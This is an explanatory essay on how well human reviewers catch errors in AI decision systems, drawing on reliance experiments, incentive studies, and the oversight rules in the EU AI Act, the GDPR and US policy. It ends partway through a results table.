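# What low-stakes experiments on reliance show about human oversight of AI

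## What a reliance experiment measures and what a safeguard needs

Human oversight of AI means that a person watches what an AI system produces and steps in when the output is wrong or harmful. Examples include a radiologist who checks an AI reading of a scan and a caseworker who can overrule a computed risk score. Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires such oversight for high-risk systems. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, consider oversight effective to the extent that it makes harm less likely and less severe. This standard is demanding because a person can look at and approve every output without preventing any harm.

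Researchers have mostly studied whether reviewers meet this standard through experiments on reliance, which means acting on an AI system's output. Reliance differs from trust, which is an attitude that researchers usually measure with a questionnaire. Someone may distrust a system but have to rely on it anyway. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 reliance experiments and concluded that trust ratings do not necessarily show whether people rely on the AI when they should. Overreliance means accepting a wrong output. A common explanation for it is automation bias, the tendency to follow an automated system, or to stop checking because it is there, when other evidence shows that the system is wrong.

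### How the experiment runs

Researchers recruit participants, typically through an online platform where people do small jobs for pay. Raees and Papangelis reviewed 22 experiments, which had about 309 participants on average. Twenty of the experiments used laypeople or crowd workers. Each participant works through a series of cases whose right answers the researchers already know. In most of the experiments, the participant first gives an answer, then sees the AI's answer, and then decides whether to change their own. In seven of the experiments, the researchers wrote or simulated the AI's advice instead of using a real AI.

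Asking participants for an answer before they see the AI's advice lets researchers check whether the advice changed anyone's mind, but it also changes the task. Participants who have committed to an answer have already worked on the problem independently, whereas many reviewers at work see the AI's output before they have formed a view. *To Recommend or Not to Recommend* (2025) surveys literature suggesting that giving a provisional answer can make people less likely to accept AI advice, whether the advice is right or wrong.

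Reliance experiments deliberately include a lot of wrong advice from the AI. If each participant sees a dozen cases and the AI errs once in a hundred, most participants will never see an error, and the experiment will show little about how people handle one. *To Recommend or Not to Recommend* tested 35 emergency, surgical and critical care clinicians on simulated trauma patients and gave each clinician twelve recommendations, three of them wrong. The researchers wanted enough errors to study overreliance, but not so many that the clinicians would stop believing the system. *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (Anthis, Cha and colleagues, 2026) set the error rate at 10%, 30% or 50%. In *Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025), an experiment on emissions tables, the AI was wrong on four of the seven items that counted.

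Kaur, Salimzadeh and Gadiraju (2026), in *Incentive-Tuning*, examined 97 studies with crowd workers and found that nearly all of those that described their pay offered a fixed sum. Forty-seven of the studies added a bonus. One paid a dollar for finishing and up to a dollar more for accurate forecasts. An experiment that ties part of the pay to performance in this way is called an incentivized study.

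### What is at stake, and for whom

Stakes are what the reviewer, or the person affected, stands to gain or lose from a decision. They are hypothetical when participants earn the same fee whatever they answer and the patient or defendant is fictional. They are small but real when participants lose part of a bonus for a wrong answer. They are consequential when someone could lose their health, income or liberty because of a wrong decision, or the reviewer could lose their job.

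An experiment's topic is a poor guide to its stakes. *Towards a Science of Human-AI Decision Making* (2021), a survey of the earlier literature, found that most studies took their tasks from fields such as justice, medicine and finance but seldom used experts as participants. A crowd worker paid a flat fee to predict whether a defendant will reoffend is making a hypothetical decision. A bonus makes the stakes real, but Kaur and colleagues warn that money can then become the main motive, rather than the perceived importance of the decision.

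The stakes of a consequential decision also differ between the person making it and the people it affects, and the label "high-stakes" obscures this difference. A benefits officer may lose nothing by approving an error that deprives a family of its income, and may get into trouble for delaying a correct decision.

### Catch rate and false override rate

Each decision in a reliance experiment falls into one of four cells.

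| | AI output is wrong | AI output is right |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewer accepts it | Missed error | Correct acceptance |
| Reviewer rejects or changes it | Catch | False override |

The catch rate is the number of catches divided by the number of wrong outputs. The false override rate is the number of false overrides divided by the number of right outputs. Papers use different names for these rates and, more problematically, count different cases. In *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), a "hit" is an error correctly rejected, so its hit rate is a catch rate. In *Beyond AI advice* (2026), a "hit" is correct advice accepted, and the calculation includes only cases in which the person at first disagreed with the AI. This excludes cases where the person and the AI made the same mistake, which are among the errors a reviewer is least likely to catch.

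A catch rate means little without the false override rate. *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (2026) points out that a checker who faces no limit on false alarms or penalty for them could detect every error by rejecting everything. Even together, the two rates do not show whether review helps, because that also depends on how often the AI is wrong.

Suppose a reviewer has a catch rate of 70% and a false override rate of 4%, and that every catch fixes the error and every false override creates a new one. The table shows this reviewer's results over 1,000 cases with three different AI systems.

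| AI errors before review | Errors missed | False overrides | Errors after review |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 150 | 20 | 170 |
| 50 | 15 | 38 | 53 |
| 10 | 3 | about 40 | about 43 |

With the first system, which has an error rate an experimenter might choose, the reviewer removes two thirds of the errors. With the second, the same reviewer, working equally well, leaves slightly more errors than the AI made alone. Right outputs are so common there that wrongly overriding a small percentage of them adds more errors than correcting a large percentage of the wrong ones removes. More than half of the reviewer's overrides (38 of 73) are mistakes. With the third system, review roughly quadruples the errors.

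If the AI's error rate is *p*, the catch rate is *c* and the false override rate is *f*, review removes errors from a share *pc* of all cases and adds errors to a share (1 − *p*)*f*. It therefore reduces total errors only if *p* is greater than *f*/(*c* + *f*). For this reviewer, the break-even error rate is 0.04/0.74, or about 5.4%.

This result depends partly on the assumption that all errors are equally bad, which is untrue in many workplaces. If a missed error does ten times the damage of a false override, review of the second system cuts the damage from 500 units to 188 and is well worth having. A false override may also do little harm if it only sends the case to a colleague for a second look.

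The two rates can also change within the same person. *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) treats the search for errors as a signal detection problem, which separates how well someone can tell wrong outputs from right ones (sensitivity) from how much evidence they want before rejecting one (the criterion). In the standard version of the model, the reviewer above could become more suspicious and catch 90% of errors with no gain in skill, but the false override rate would rise to about 16%. This would reduce the remaining errors from 170 to about 130 if the AI made 500 errors, but increase them from 53 to about 157 if it made 50. If the reviewer instead grew more reluctant to override and caught only half of the errors, the false override rate would fall to about 1%, and about 36 errors would remain when the AI made 50. So a low catch rate can be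 the sensible response to a good AI system, provided that misses and false overrides are about equally harmful.

### How duty differs from the experiment

Levitt and List (2007), in *What Do Laboratory Experiments Measuring Social Preferences Reveal about the Real World?*, argued that behaviour in economic experiments depends on factors other than money that differ between the laboratory and ordinary life, including the stakes, the context and how closely people are watched. At least eight such differences matter for the review of AI output, and most of them could raise or lower the catch rate.

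The most obvious difference is the size of the stakes. A reviewer who knows that a mistake could injure a patient has more reason to check the machine's recommendation than a participant who could earn a small bonus. But higher stakes also make it more frightening to overrule the machine and be wrong. The EDPS's *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), a briefing from the EU's data protection supervisor, describes operators who avoid overriding a system because they fear the consequences if its recommendation turns out to be correct.

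Accountability, the expectation of having to justify a decision to someone who can reward or punish, can also either improve or weaken oversight. People who must explain themselves may look harder at the evidence. But if managers ask for reasons only when a reviewer departs from the AI, accepting its recommendation becomes the safe choice for the reviewer. Levitt and List stress that participants in experiments also know that someone is recording their behaviour and will study it afterwards, which may make them more careful than an official whose routine approvals nobody reads.

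The error rate also affects what reviewers expect. A participant who sees a wrong answer every few minutes learns to expect more of them. Someone who has seen three hundred good outputs in a row has little reason to suspect the next, although a strange output might also stand out more. Experiments are usually over within an hour, while a job lasts for years, which is long enough to learn where a particular system tends to fail and also to get bored with it. Gaube and colleagues consider people poorly suited to long periods of passive monitoring.

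Expertise should help, since specialists can recognise errors that laypeople cannot. It helps less if the AI fails mainly on cases that specialists also find hard, or if specialists consider the system more expert than they are. Professionals also tend to have information beyond the AI's output. A doctor can examine the patient or telephone the family, whereas a participant in an experiment often sees only what the researchers put on the screen. This extra information is probably the strongest reason to expect professionals to catch more errors at work than participants do in experiments. But it has to arrive in time and in one place, and the advantage disappears if the reviewer sees little more than a score.

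A reliance experiment gives participants the authority and time to override advice, which they can reject with a click. At work, an override may require a form or a supervisor's consent. The EDPS briefing describes a Polish system that sorted unemployed people into categories of support between 2014 and 2019. Employment advisers had formal power to change its classifications, but they had heavy workloads and little training, and some local managers discouraged or prohibited changes. Targets can have a similar effect. In Robodebt, the Australian scheme that matched tax and welfare records to recover supposed overpayments, many employees passed debt notices without proper review while management pressed for volume. In such an office, the catch rate will be low even if every employee can see the errors. Some reviewers do have more time than any participant, since a judge may be able to take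 days over a decision that a crowd worker makes in a minute.

Last, errors differ in how convincing they are. Experimenters choose theirs and may try to make them realistic, as *To Recommend or Not to Recommend* did by putting its wrong recommendations on borderline cases. A deployed system may make cruder mistakes that any attentive reader would catch, such as a garbled name, but it may also make fluent ones with a plausible explanation attached. Somebody may also want the error to get through. Levitt and List remark that outside the laboratory, sophisticated people can design institutions to exploit the weaknesses of those they deal with. An ordinary reliance experiment includes nobody trying to exploit the reviewer's weaknesses, such as a fraudster who shapes an application so that both the AI and its reviewer will pass it.

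### Whether an effect exists, and how large it is

The experiments are still useful, but these differences limit what can be carried over. Kessler and Vesterlund (2015), in *The External Validity of Laboratory Experiments*, separate the direction of an effect from its size and argue that most laboratory studies in economics aim only at the direction. They borrow a framework in which an outcome *Y* depends on many causes, *X*₁ to *X*ₙ, and an experiment varies *X*₁ while holding the others constant. The measured size holds elsewhere only if the effect of *X*₁ is linear and separable from the effects of all the other causes. The direction holds if increasing *X*₁ always moves *Y* the same way and the other causes do not reverse that effect.

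If putting a persuasive explanation next to the AI's answer lowers the catch rate among crowd workers, a hospital has some reason to expect it to lower the rate among its own staff too, unless something about the staff, such as their training, reverses the effect. But the hospital has almost no reason to expect the same numbers, because any of the eight differences could change the starting rate, the size of the drop, or both.

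A psychologist interested in automation bias may need only the direction of an effect, but someone deciding whether a human check makes an AI system safe enough to use needs its size. Suppose the reviewer in the worked example catches 35% of errors at work instead of 70%, with the same false override rate of 4%. The AI error rate at which review starts to help then rises from 5.4% to 10.3%. For systems with error rates between those figures, a check that looked worthwhile in the experiment adds errors at work.

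## Laws that require human oversight and the case against them

An oversight mandate legally requires that a person review, or be able to override, an automated decision. Lawmakers who write one assume that reviewers will catch enough errors to make the system acceptable, but they seldom say how many would be enough. The European Union has two mandates, one in the AI Act of 2024 and an older one in its data protection law.

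### What the AI Act asks of reviewers and their employers

Article 14 of the AI Act covers "high-risk" systems. The European Commission's *AI Act* overview gives examples such as software that sorts CVs, scores exams or rates people's credit. The article mainly binds the provider, the company that develops the system and puts it on the market. The provider must design the system so that people can oversee it effectively, to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. The official text on the Commission's *Article 14* page lists five abilities that overseers must have, "as appropriate and proportionate".

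The people who oversee an AI system must be able to understand what it can and cannot do, and to monitor it for anomalies. This is difficult if even the provider doesn't fully understand the system. In *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment*, Punzi, Tramacere and colleagues (2026) looked at hiring tools built on another company's general-purpose model. They argue that the tool's provider may not get enough technical information about that model, and that the employer may then struggle to oversee the tool.

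The AI Act also requires that human overseers be able to stay aware of automation bias. This is an unusual legal requirement because awareness is a state of mind, which an inspector cannot easily check. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, examine how hard the requirement will be to enforce and argue that the Act's focus on providers does not adequately address design and context as causes of the bias.

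Overseers must be able to interpret the output correctly. A score of 7 out of 10 could mean a 70% chance of some event, or only a higher rank than most other people, and a reviewer who confuses the two will misjudge the case. Overseers must also be able to disregard, override or reverse the output, or decide not to use the system. Finally, they must be able to halt the system with a stop button or something similar, a requirement that suits moving machines better than systems that process benefit claims.

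A reviewer must be *able* to do all of these things, but Article 14 does not set a share of errors that reviewers must catch or require anyone to measure how many they do catch. It requires an actual check only for remote biometric identification, such as face recognition, where two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. EU or national law can waive this requirement for policing, migration, border control and asylum.

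Article 26 binds the deployer, the organisation that uses the system. According to the European Commission's *Article 26* page, the deployer must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. It must also monitor the system, suspend its use if it may present a risk, and keep the system's automatic logs for at least six months. But deployers can organise their own resources, so the article does not limit how many cases a reviewer must handle in an hour. The logs may show how often reviewers overrode the system, but someone would have to work out which outputs were wrong to know how often they should have.

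None of these duties applies yet. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025) timeline, updated in October 2026, they start on 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses listed in the Act's Annex III, which include hiring, and on 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that other EU safety laws regulate. Legislators postponed both dates in an amending regulation published in July 2026, partly because the technical standards were not ready. By October the standards bodies had published only one, on quality management, so providers still have no official standard for what effective oversight involves.

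### The GDPR and the American rules

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which already applies, gives people a right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The right does not cover decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or based on the person's explicit consent. If the exception is based on a contract or consent, the person can still demand human intervention, give their view and contest the decision.

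A person can therefore be involved before a decision is made, or afterwards in response to a complaint. Involvement beforehand can take the decision outside Article 22, because the decision is then no longer solely automated. Regulators have tried to stop organisations from using such involvement to avoid Article 22, and the UK's data protection authority has said that rubber-stamping does not count. The EU's Court of Justice went further in its SCHUFA judgment of December 2023. It held that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender draws strongly on the score, even though an employee of the lender formally makes the choice.

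Article 22 may change. The digital rights group EDRi warned in a 2026 position paper that the European Commission's proposed reforms could reduce human intervention to a formality. EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) later noted that a draft from the member states appeared to drop the changes to Article 22. White's *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* reported that the member states agreed their negotiating position in October 2026, but they still had to negotiate the final law.

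The United States has no general equivalent of Article 14. Its main federal rule is memorandum M-25-21, which the White House's Office of Management and Budget issued in April 2025. It tells agencies to ensure human oversight, intervention and accountability for "high-impact" AI, meaning AI whose output is a principal basis for decisions with significant effects on people's rights or safety. It also requires agencies to train the people who operate such systems and, where appropriate, to offer those affected a timely human review and a chance to appeal. Washington State passed a law in 2020 that requires "meaningful human review" when government agencies use facial recognition in high-impact decisions.

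### Green's two flaws

Green (2022), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, surveyed 41 policy documents from around the world and argued that most of the effort to require human oversight is misdirected. Twenty-three were laws or bills, eight were official guidance, and the other ten concerned American risk-assessment tools for criminal justice and child welfare.

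Twenty of the documents restrict decisions made solely by automated means, as the GDPR does. Fourteen stress that a human must keep discretion. Canada's directive on automated decisions, for example, requires a human to make the final decision in high-impact federal cases. The remaining seven call for "meaningful" oversight without defining it precisely. They seem to call for a reviewer who can disagree with the algorithm, understands how it works, and weighs all the relevant information instead of depending on the score.

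The first flaw, according to Green, is that people cannot provide the oversight that any of these policies require. Restrictions on solely automated decisions change little in courts and child welfare offices, where a human already makes the final decision, and elsewhere an agency can avoid them by adding a nominal reviewer. Letting people override a system does not help if they choose the wrong outputs to override. The measures meant to make oversight meaningful do not help much either. Green cites studies in which explanations made people trust wrong recommendations more, and research in which automation bias persisted despite training and explicit instructions to verify the system.

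The second flaw is that the rules make bad systems look acceptable. An agency can promote an algorithm as more accurate than its staff, then answer critics by saying that the staff have the last word. Green's example is the Austrian employment service, which praised its algorithm's objectivity but also described it as only a "second opinion". The reviewer can also take the blame for the system's errors. After Detroit police arrested a man because of a false face-recognition match, the police chief blamed sloppy detective work, although the chief also admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time.

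Green finds the same problem in *State v. Loomis* (2016), in which Wisconsin's Supreme Court allowed judges to consult the COMPAS risk score when sentencing defendants, provided that the score did not determine the sentence. There is no reason to use the score unless it changes some sentences, and if it does, the court needed to ask whether it was good enough. Giving judges discretion does not show that it was.

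Some guidance treats very frequent agreement between reviewers and the system as a sign that oversight is empty and the decision is really automated. Green objects that an algorithm that needs regular overrides should be repaired or dropped. Frequent agreement can also mean that the system is usually right. If a system errs in 1% of cases, a perfect reviewer would agree with it 99% of the time, almost as often as one who approves everything.

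Green proposes replacing human oversight with "institutional oversight." Before adopting an algorithm, an agency would have to justify in writing why the algorithm suits the decision. The algorithm's role should be smaller when the decision calls for more individual judgment or the algorithm is less trustworthy. If the agency wants staff to review the output, it would have to provide evidence that they can. The public or an elected body would then have to approve the plan. Green models this step on an ordinance in Cambridge, Massachusetts, that requires city departments to get the council's approval for surveillance technology.

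Green wants agencies to provide evidence first from quick, low-stakes experiments on laypeople, then from experiments with practitioners, and finally from monitoring once the system is in use. Green therefore treats studies of crowd workers as a first filter, and writes that they shed light on "some behaviors" of experts. Green's verdict on existing policies is much more sweeping, and a good part of the support for it comes from low-stakes experiments on laypeople.

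### The Green and Chen experiments

Green ran the most important of these with the computer scientist Yiling Chen. In *Disparate Interactions* (2019), they recruited more than 500 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks. Each participant read short profiles of 25 real defendants and estimated how likely each one was to miss a court date or be arrested if released before trial. Some participants also saw a risk score from a model the researchers had trained on past cases.

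Participants earned $2 for finishing and up to $2 more for accuracy, which came to at most eight cents per defendant. A standard formula reduced the bonus in proportion to the square of the gap between the estimate and the outcome. If a defendant missed court, estimating 60% instead of 90% cost the participant a little over one cent.

The score made people's estimates more accurate, but people who saw the score still did worse than the score alone. They could not judge their own accuracy or the model's. The score also raised their estimates of risk for Black defendants and lowered them for white defendants. In a second 2019 paper, *The Principles and Limits of Algorithm-in-the-Loop Decision Making*, Green and Chen added a task about loans and compared ways of presenting the advice. Asking participants for their own estimate first helped them use the advice better, but giving them explanations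 did not.

In a larger experiment in 2021, 2,140 laypeople made decisions as well as predictions. In the pretrial task, the score made participants more sensitive to risk, which increased the racial disparity in detention by 1.9%. In a task about government loans, the score made them more cautious, which reduced the aid they gave by 8.3%.

These experiments are careful, but they cannot show what people do with information that the model lacks, which is what an oversight mandate relies on. The profiles contained little that the model did not already use, and participants could not ask for more. A well-fitted model is hard to beat under these conditions, so most departures from its score were likely to make the estimate worse. People's failure to notice that they had nothing to add is still a real finding. But a judge hears from lawyers and may learn things that the model does not include,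 such as that the defendant has just found a job or that the prosecution's case is weak.

The experiments also did not measure how often participants caught the system's errors. A 30% risk estimate is not wrong just because the defendant later misses court, and no participant had to notice a gross error, such as the system attaching another man's criminal record to the file. Reviewers might catch such errors even if they are poor at making small adjustments to probabilities.

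It is also unclear whether higher stakes improve or worsen oversight. A judge who knows that a released defendant could commit a crime that makes the news has more reason to think carefully than a participant in an experiment who could lose a cent, but also more reason to detain people with low risk scores. Green cites records from several US jurisdictions where judges often overrode recommendations to release defendants. This is consistent with the laboratory finding that people override badly, though fear of blame may explain it better than an inability to judge risk.

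So the experiments give good reason to expect that a risk score will change officials' decisions in ways its designers did not intend, and that officials will often misjudge when to trust it. They are much weaker evidence that officials cannot catch errors. Green also cites evidence from practice, which is mixed. Police in London judged face-recognition matches to be correct three times as often as they were, while staff at a child-welfare hotline in Pennsylvania overrode many of their algorithm's errors.

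Later evidence on decisions in general supports part of the critique. *Humanwashing* (Wilson, Swana and colleagues, 2026) cites a review of more than a hundred studies in which people and AI together performed worse, on average, than whichever was better alone. Combining them hurt performance where the AI was better than the people and helped where it was not. Agencies usually adopt algorithms because they expect them to outperform staff, so mandated oversight may make their decisions worse on average. However, average performance is a poor measure of a safeguard whose main purpose may be to stop a few very harmful errors.

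### An experiment on biased hiring advice

In a newer experiment, *No Thoughts Just AI*, Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025) tested whether people correct an AI system that favours one race. The 528 participants with usable data came from Prolific, another site for paid online studies. They received $8.65 for about 25 minutes, and the paper mentions no bonus for good choices.

In each of four rounds, participants had four minutes to read five résumés and choose three people to interview. The researchers had matched four of the applicants for quality, two of them White and two Black, Asian or Hispanic. The fifth was unqualified and served as an attention check. Participants chose without AI in the first round. In the other rounds they saw simulated AI recommendations that were neutral, moderately biased or severely biased.

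Because four applicants were qualified and participants had to choose three, one group always got two places and the other got one. For high-status jobs, White applicants got two of the three places in 49% of rounds without AI. When a moderately biased AI favoured White applicants about 74% of the time, participants favoured them 75% of the time. When the AI always favoured White applicants, participants did so 90% of the time. Bias in the other direction had a similar effect. Hiring experience did not noticeably change the results. Some participants followed the recommendations even though they rated them as poor.

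The larger share was always two places out of three, so the 90% figure means that White applicants got about 63% of the interview places, compared with 50% in the rounds without AI. That is serious discrimination if an employer repeats it over thousands of applications, but participants did not reject nine in ten of the other applicants.

The experiment probably overstates how readily a recruiter would follow the AI against a clearly better applicant. The résumés were matched in quality, so participants who let the AI choose between them did not pick a worse person. The researchers also did not ask anyone to look for discrimination, which a trained reviewer under Article 26 might have to do. They told participants that they wanted to compare human and AI recommendations and see whether the AI improved efficiency.

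The experiment may not overstate what happens with close calls, which are common when many qualified people apply. People are inattentive outside the laboratory too. Participants picked the unqualified applicant in 15% of rounds, and the researchers excluded those rounds, so the published figures describe people who were at least reading the résumés. A bias in choosing between equally qualified applicants is almost impossible to see in any single case, even for a conscientious reviewer. An employer would find it by adding up results across applicants, which is closer to Green's institutional oversight than to a human check on each decision.

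### Oversight for reasons other than accuracy

One reply to Green is that human oversight serves purposes other than accuracy. People may have a claim to be judged by someone who can hear them out, and a decision may be more legitimate if an identifiable official answers for it. Green accepts some of this, agreeing that decisions that depend on ethics or context need human judgment, and cites evidence that people find decisions by algorithms less fair and even dehumanising.

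However, the reply is a weak defence of routine review. An official who approves two hundred files in an afternoon hasn't heard anyone out. If the public accepts a system because it believes that a human considered each case, and nobody did, the system gains legitimacy from a false belief, as in Green's second flaw.

The reply is much stronger for contestability, meaning a person's ability to challenge a decision and get an answer. Green objects that a right to human intervention burdens people who have already been harmed and may lack the means or knowledge to use it. This seems right. Green also argues that the review is unlikely to improve decisions because people judge algorithms badly, but the experiments behind this argument did not involve anyone who had challenged a decision.

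Complaints matter because they bring in new information and because contested decisions are probably wrong more often than decisions overall. The reviewer from the previous section catches 70% of errors and wrongly overrides 4% of correct outputs. If this reviewer checks every output of a system that errs in 1% of cases, the number of errors roughly quadruples. Now suppose the same reviewer sees only contested decisions, and 20% of those are wrong. Among 1,000 such decisions there are 200 errors. The reviewer misses 60 of them and adds 32, which leaves 92, less than half the original number.

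### Conditions under which oversight might work

Other researchers accept that oversight often fails and try to identify what it needs to work. Sterz and colleagues, in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024), argue that the overseer needs four things: real influence over the system and its effects (causal power), adequate knowledge of the situation (epistemic access), self-control, and intentions that fit the role. The table compares these conditions with the AI Act and with the usual reliance experiment.

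| Condition | Provision in Articles 14 and 26 | Usual reliance experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Causal power | Ability to override and stop; authority | Complete, since a click rejects the advice |
| Epistemic access | Ability to understand and interpret; competence and training | Limited to what is on the screen |
| Self-control | Awareness of automation bias | Helped by short sessions |
| Fitting intentions | Nothing specific on the reviewer's incentives | Depends on a small bonus, or on goodwill |

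The experiments therefore likely overstate how well a reviewer performs with little real power to override the system, like the Polish employment advisers whose managers discouraged changes. They likely understate how well a reviewer performs with much more information about the case than the system has. The Act's text covers power and knowledge fairly well, but it leaves the reviewer's motives almost entirely to the employer.

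In terms of Langer and colleagues' signal detection model, a warning about automation bias may make reviewers more suspicious without making them better at telling correct outputs from wrong ones. An agency could test this by measuring how often reviewers override correct outputs as well as how often they catch wrong ones.

In *Institutionalised Distrust and Human Oversight of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), Johann Laux assumes that overseers will sometimes be incompetent or have bad incentives. Laux distinguishes oversight that is part of making a decision, as when a judge consults a score, from oversight that corrects a decision which would otherwise stand. Laux also borrows safeguards from democratic government, such as requiring overseers to justify their decisions, limiting their terms and having them decide collectively.

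The effect of adding a second reviewer depends on how the two decide. Suppose each has the rates used above and they make mistakes independently. If either can reject an output, as in the Act's rule for biometric matches, together they catch 91% of errors but wrongly reject about 8% of correct outputs. This suits a face-recognition match that could lead to an arrest. If both must agree to override an output, they catch only 49% of errors but wrongly override just 0.16% of correct outputs. For the system that errs in 1% of cases, the second rule cuts errors from ten per thousand to about seven, whereas a single reviewer would raise them to about 43. Real reviewers would gain less from either rule, because they will often misjudge the same outputs.

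These proposals respond to the claim that human oversight cannot work, but they do not show that it works under the current mandates. The conditions come largely from theory and from research on other tasks. An agency that met all four of Sterz and colleagues' conditions would still have to test its reviewers, as Green asks, to learn what share of errors they catch. No condition on the reviewer can resolve Green's objection to systems that would be unjust even if they were accurate. A perfect check on face-recognition matches would prevent false arrests, but it would also make it easier for the police to defend surveillance that many people do not want at all.

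## Experiments that pay reviewers for accuracy

If participants in reliance experiments miss AI errors because they have little to lose, paying them more for accuracy should make them miss fewer. Researchers can test this by varying the payment while keeping the task the same. Few have done so, and their results differ, partly because working harder helps people catch only some errors.

### How experimenters usually pay

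In the crowd-work studies that Kaur and colleagues reviewed, bonuses most often depended on performance. In one study, participants earned five cents for each item they labelled correctly. In another, everyone whose accuracy exceeded 65% received $5. In a third, participants earned five cents for a correct prediction and lost two cents for a wrong one.

Researchers mostly set these sums by rule of thumb, and only 12 of the 97 papers discuss how the incentives may have affected the results. More than a third give a purpose for the incentives, usually to make the experiment more realistic. But if every participant gets the same offer, researchers can't tell whether the offer changed how they behaved.

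A flat fee does not remove all stakes either. In *Incentivizing High Quality Crowdwork*, Ho, Slivkins and colleagues (2015) concluded from their experiments that workers on Mechanical Turk believe a client may reject very poor work. An experiment that compares a bonus with a flat fee therefore compares higher stakes with lower ones. If the two groups perform alike, the flat-fee group may already have been trying hard.

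### Errors that effort can catch

In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2023) treat overreliance as a choice. They propose that people weigh the effort of checking an AI's answer against the benefit of getting it right, and accept the answer when checking doesn't seem worth it. (*When Thinking Pays Off* (2025) later developed a formal model of overreliance.) Vasconcelos and colleagues tested the idea with mazes in which a simulated AI named an exit and participants could accept it or trace the route themselves.

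In Study 4, 114 participants worked on hard mazes, earning one cent per correct answer on half of them and 50 cents on the other half. They accepted fewer of the AI's wrong answers at the higher rate. The estimated difference was 0.93 on the statistical model's scale (95% interval 0.41 to 1.46). If that scale is log-odds, as is usual for yes-or-no outcomes, someone who accepted half of the wrong answers when paid one cent per correct answer would accept about 28% of them when paid 50 cents (95% interval 19% to 40%).

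Half of the participants also saw the AI's proposed route drawn on the maze, so that a wrong answer appeared as a line running through a wall. This reduced overreliance (by 2.47 on the same scale) much more than the fifty-fold increase in pay did. In another of the experiments, the line changed colour after it crossed a wall, and the 15 participants who saw this version accepted no wrong answers.

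Effort limits how many errors people find in a maze. Anyone patient enough can find them, but looking takes work. Ability is the limit when a reviewer lacks the knowledge or information to recognise an error, however hard they look. Ho and colleagues found the same division in ordinary crowd work, where bonuses raised quality only on tasks that more effort could improve, and only when the bonus was large enough to notice.

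The maze result probably overstates how much more careful a pay rise would make someone who reviews AI output all day. Each participant saw both sums, one after the other. The researchers chose this design because people judge a sum against a reference point, but it leaves open whether 50 cents made participants unusually careful or one cent made them unusually careless. Some participants also said they enjoyed the mazes, and few people would enjoy reviewing hundreds of benefit claims.

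Vasconcelos and colleagues suggest that high stakes might discourage overreliance as the bonus did, but they warn that their findings may not extend to tasks such as predicting whether a defendant will reoffend. People value gains and losses differently, so the prospect of a harmful mistake could change reliance in ways that a bonus does not. Checking the AI can also be harder in high-stakes work than in a maze task. Vasconcelos and colleagues cite a study in which clinicians had no time to read explanations of individual predictions and asked instead for evidence that someone had validated the tool.

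### Errors that effort cannot catch

The emissions experiment by Beck and colleagues found no clear effect of paying for accuracy. Its 2,784 participants received £1.95 each to look at company tables and check figures that an AI had supposedly extracted from them. Half could earn another £0.75 by finishing among the most accurate 10%. This group made slightly more corrections, including to figures that were already right, and was no more accurate overall. With about 1,400 people in each group, the experiment would probably have detected a large effect of this bonus. The journal version, published in *Harvard Data Science Review* in April 2026, covers the same participants and reaches the same conclusion about the bonus.

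The kind of error made far more difference. The 2025 preprint gives these results:

| What the participant had to notice | Share who judged it correctly |
|---|---|
| Wrong digits, such as two that had changed places | 82% |
| A real figure from the wrong year or category | about 77% |
| A figure that broke the rules on what to count | 31% |
| That an odd-looking figure was in fact right | 21% |

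The experiment used only ten tables, so each percentage partly reflects which tables the researchers chose. The pattern is still easy to understand. Participants can spot wrong digits by comparing two numbers, but to spot a breach of the counting rules they have to understand the rules, which were unfamiliar to most people even though they were printed on every screen. The last row concerns emissions from purchased electricity, which companies can calculate in two ways. Participants who did not know this rejected a correct figure nearly four times out of five, and a stronger wish to be accurate would not have given them that knowledge.

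Beck and colleagues think participants may already have been doing their best, in which case the bonus could not have made them try harder. In support of this, participants spent an average of 55 seconds on a table whether they judged it correctly or not, which suggests that haste was not the main problem. However, once the researchers adjusted for differences between participants, those who took longer over the whole task missed fewer errors but also rejected more correct figures.

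Another result from the same experiment suggests that limited ability is only part of the explanation. Some participants had to type in the correct figure whenever they flagged one as wrong, and they flagged fewer figures and accepted more errors. If a few seconds of typing was enough to change what people accepted, they cannot all have been working at the limit of their ability. Some may have suspected an error without knowing the correct value, but others probably wanted to avoid the extra step. The small but certain effort of each correction therefore influenced participants, although a distant bonus did not. Employers add the same kind of extra work when they require a form for every override.

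Whether a reviewer misses an error through lack of effort or lack of ability also depends on training. An accountant who knows the counting rules could catch the errors that 69% of these participants missed, and would overlook them only through inattention. Trained staff would therefore do better on conceptual errors than these participants did. They may be less alert, though, because more than half of the figures that counted towards the results were wrong, which gave participants reason to stay suspicious. People with a low opinion of AI did better than enthusiasts in this experiment, but they also rejected more correct figures, which would have hurt their results more if the AI had been more accurate.

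### More suspicion or better judgement

A reviewer who stands to lose money may reject more of the AI's output without getting any better at choosing what to reject. Five experiments in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) show how much money can shift reliance, but not whether it makes people better at choosing what to reject, because the AI model's answers were nearly all wrong. The 3,132 participants answered six questions about minor visual details in films, such as the colour of a turtle in an Italian cartoon, and could always decline to answer. The researchers chose details that online text seldom mentions.

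In the first experiment, which had no bonus, people without access to AI declined to answer 36% of the questions, while people who could ask the AI declined 6%. In Studies 2 to 4, some participants gained $0.10 for a right answer, lost $0.10 for a wrong one and got nothing for declining. These sums are small, but the basic fee was only £0.30, so a perfect score would have more than doubled a participant's pay.

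| | No AI, no stakes | No AI, stakes | AI, no stakes | AI, stakes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
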